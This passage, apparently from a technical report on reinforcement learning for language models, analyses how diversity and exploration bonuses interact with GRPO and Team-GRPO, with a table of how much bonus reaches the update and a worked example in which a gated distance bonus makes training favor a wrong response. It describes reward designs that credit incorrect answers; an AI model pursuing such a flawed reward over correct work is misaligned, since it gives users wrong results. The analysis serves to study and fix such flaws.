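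The two findings are therefore compatible. DARLING shows that a strong bonus can still have an effect under GRPO with groups of eight, but it doesn't show that GRPO delivers the full bonus. Training the same Llama model with DARLING's classifier, using both GRPO and Team-GRPO with groups of two and eight, would show how much is lost. The theory predicts a large gap between the two methods with two responses and a small one with eight.

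### Which bonuses escape the problem

A bonus that depends only on the response and on earlier training is unaffected, because a response can't change the bonuses of others in its group. This is true of counts of past answers, surprise under a frozen reference model and CDE's perplexity bonus, even when they are added to the reward before GRPO subtracts the group mean. For counts, it is true only if the method computes them before adding the current group's answers. ExTra's memory includes the other responses in the current group, so its bonus depends partly on them.

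The bias therefore probably can't explain the weak results in Punjwani and Goldblum's direct test, which used random network distillation. It could have contributed to Lee and colleagues' results with DIVER, but the wording became more varied in that work, so at least part of the bonus affected the model.

Group diversity bonuses work better if the method adds them after subtracting the group's mean reward. A response's effect on its groupmates' bonuses then no longer counts against it, though it doesn't count in its favor either. The table shows how much of a symmetric pairwise bonus reaches the update, relative to the task reward, when training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The middle row follows from the same algebra as the first.

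| Where the bonus enters | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward, before GRPO subtracts the mean | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| In the advantage, after GRPO subtracts the mean | 1 | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| Through Team-GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row starts at 1 because subtracting the mean halves the task signal in a group of two, which offsets the missing half of the bonus. According to Gao and colleagues, Song and colleagues' Batch penalty keeps 3/7 of its weight with eight responses, which is correct if the penalty is part of the reward. If it is applied after standardization, as Song and colleagues' count bonus is, the share is closer to 4/7, though the exact figure depends on the standard deviation of the task rewards.

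#### When the full gradient rewards wrong answers

Correcting the update can also expose a flaw in the reward. Suppose a gate restricts the bonus to correct responses, but the bonus depends on their distance from the whole group, as in DSDR. A wrong response that differs from the correct ones then raises their bonuses, and Team-GRPO credits the wrong response for that increase.

Suppose a group has two identical correct responses and one completely different wrong one. Correct responses earn 1 + λD, with λ = 2, and wrong ones earn 0, so the rewards are 2, 2 and 0. GRPO's advantages are +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33, which favor the correct responses. Team-GRPO's are −0.5, −0.5 and +1, so training would favor the wrong one. In this example, that happens whenever λ is above 1. DSDR's weight of 0.001 is far too small to cause this, but a designer who raises the weight to get more variety could cause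 it. Measuring each correct response's distance only from other correct ones removes the incentive to produce the wrong response.

Poly-EPO deliberately gives credit to unusual wrong responses. A set of four correct algebra solutions scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while three of them plus a failed attempt at geometry score 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. Orney and colleagues see this as a way to keep the model trying a promising strategy until it succeeds. A set with no correct response scores zero, so nonsense earns nothing on problems the model always fails. On problems it usually solves, however, the objective can still favor an unusual wrong answer.
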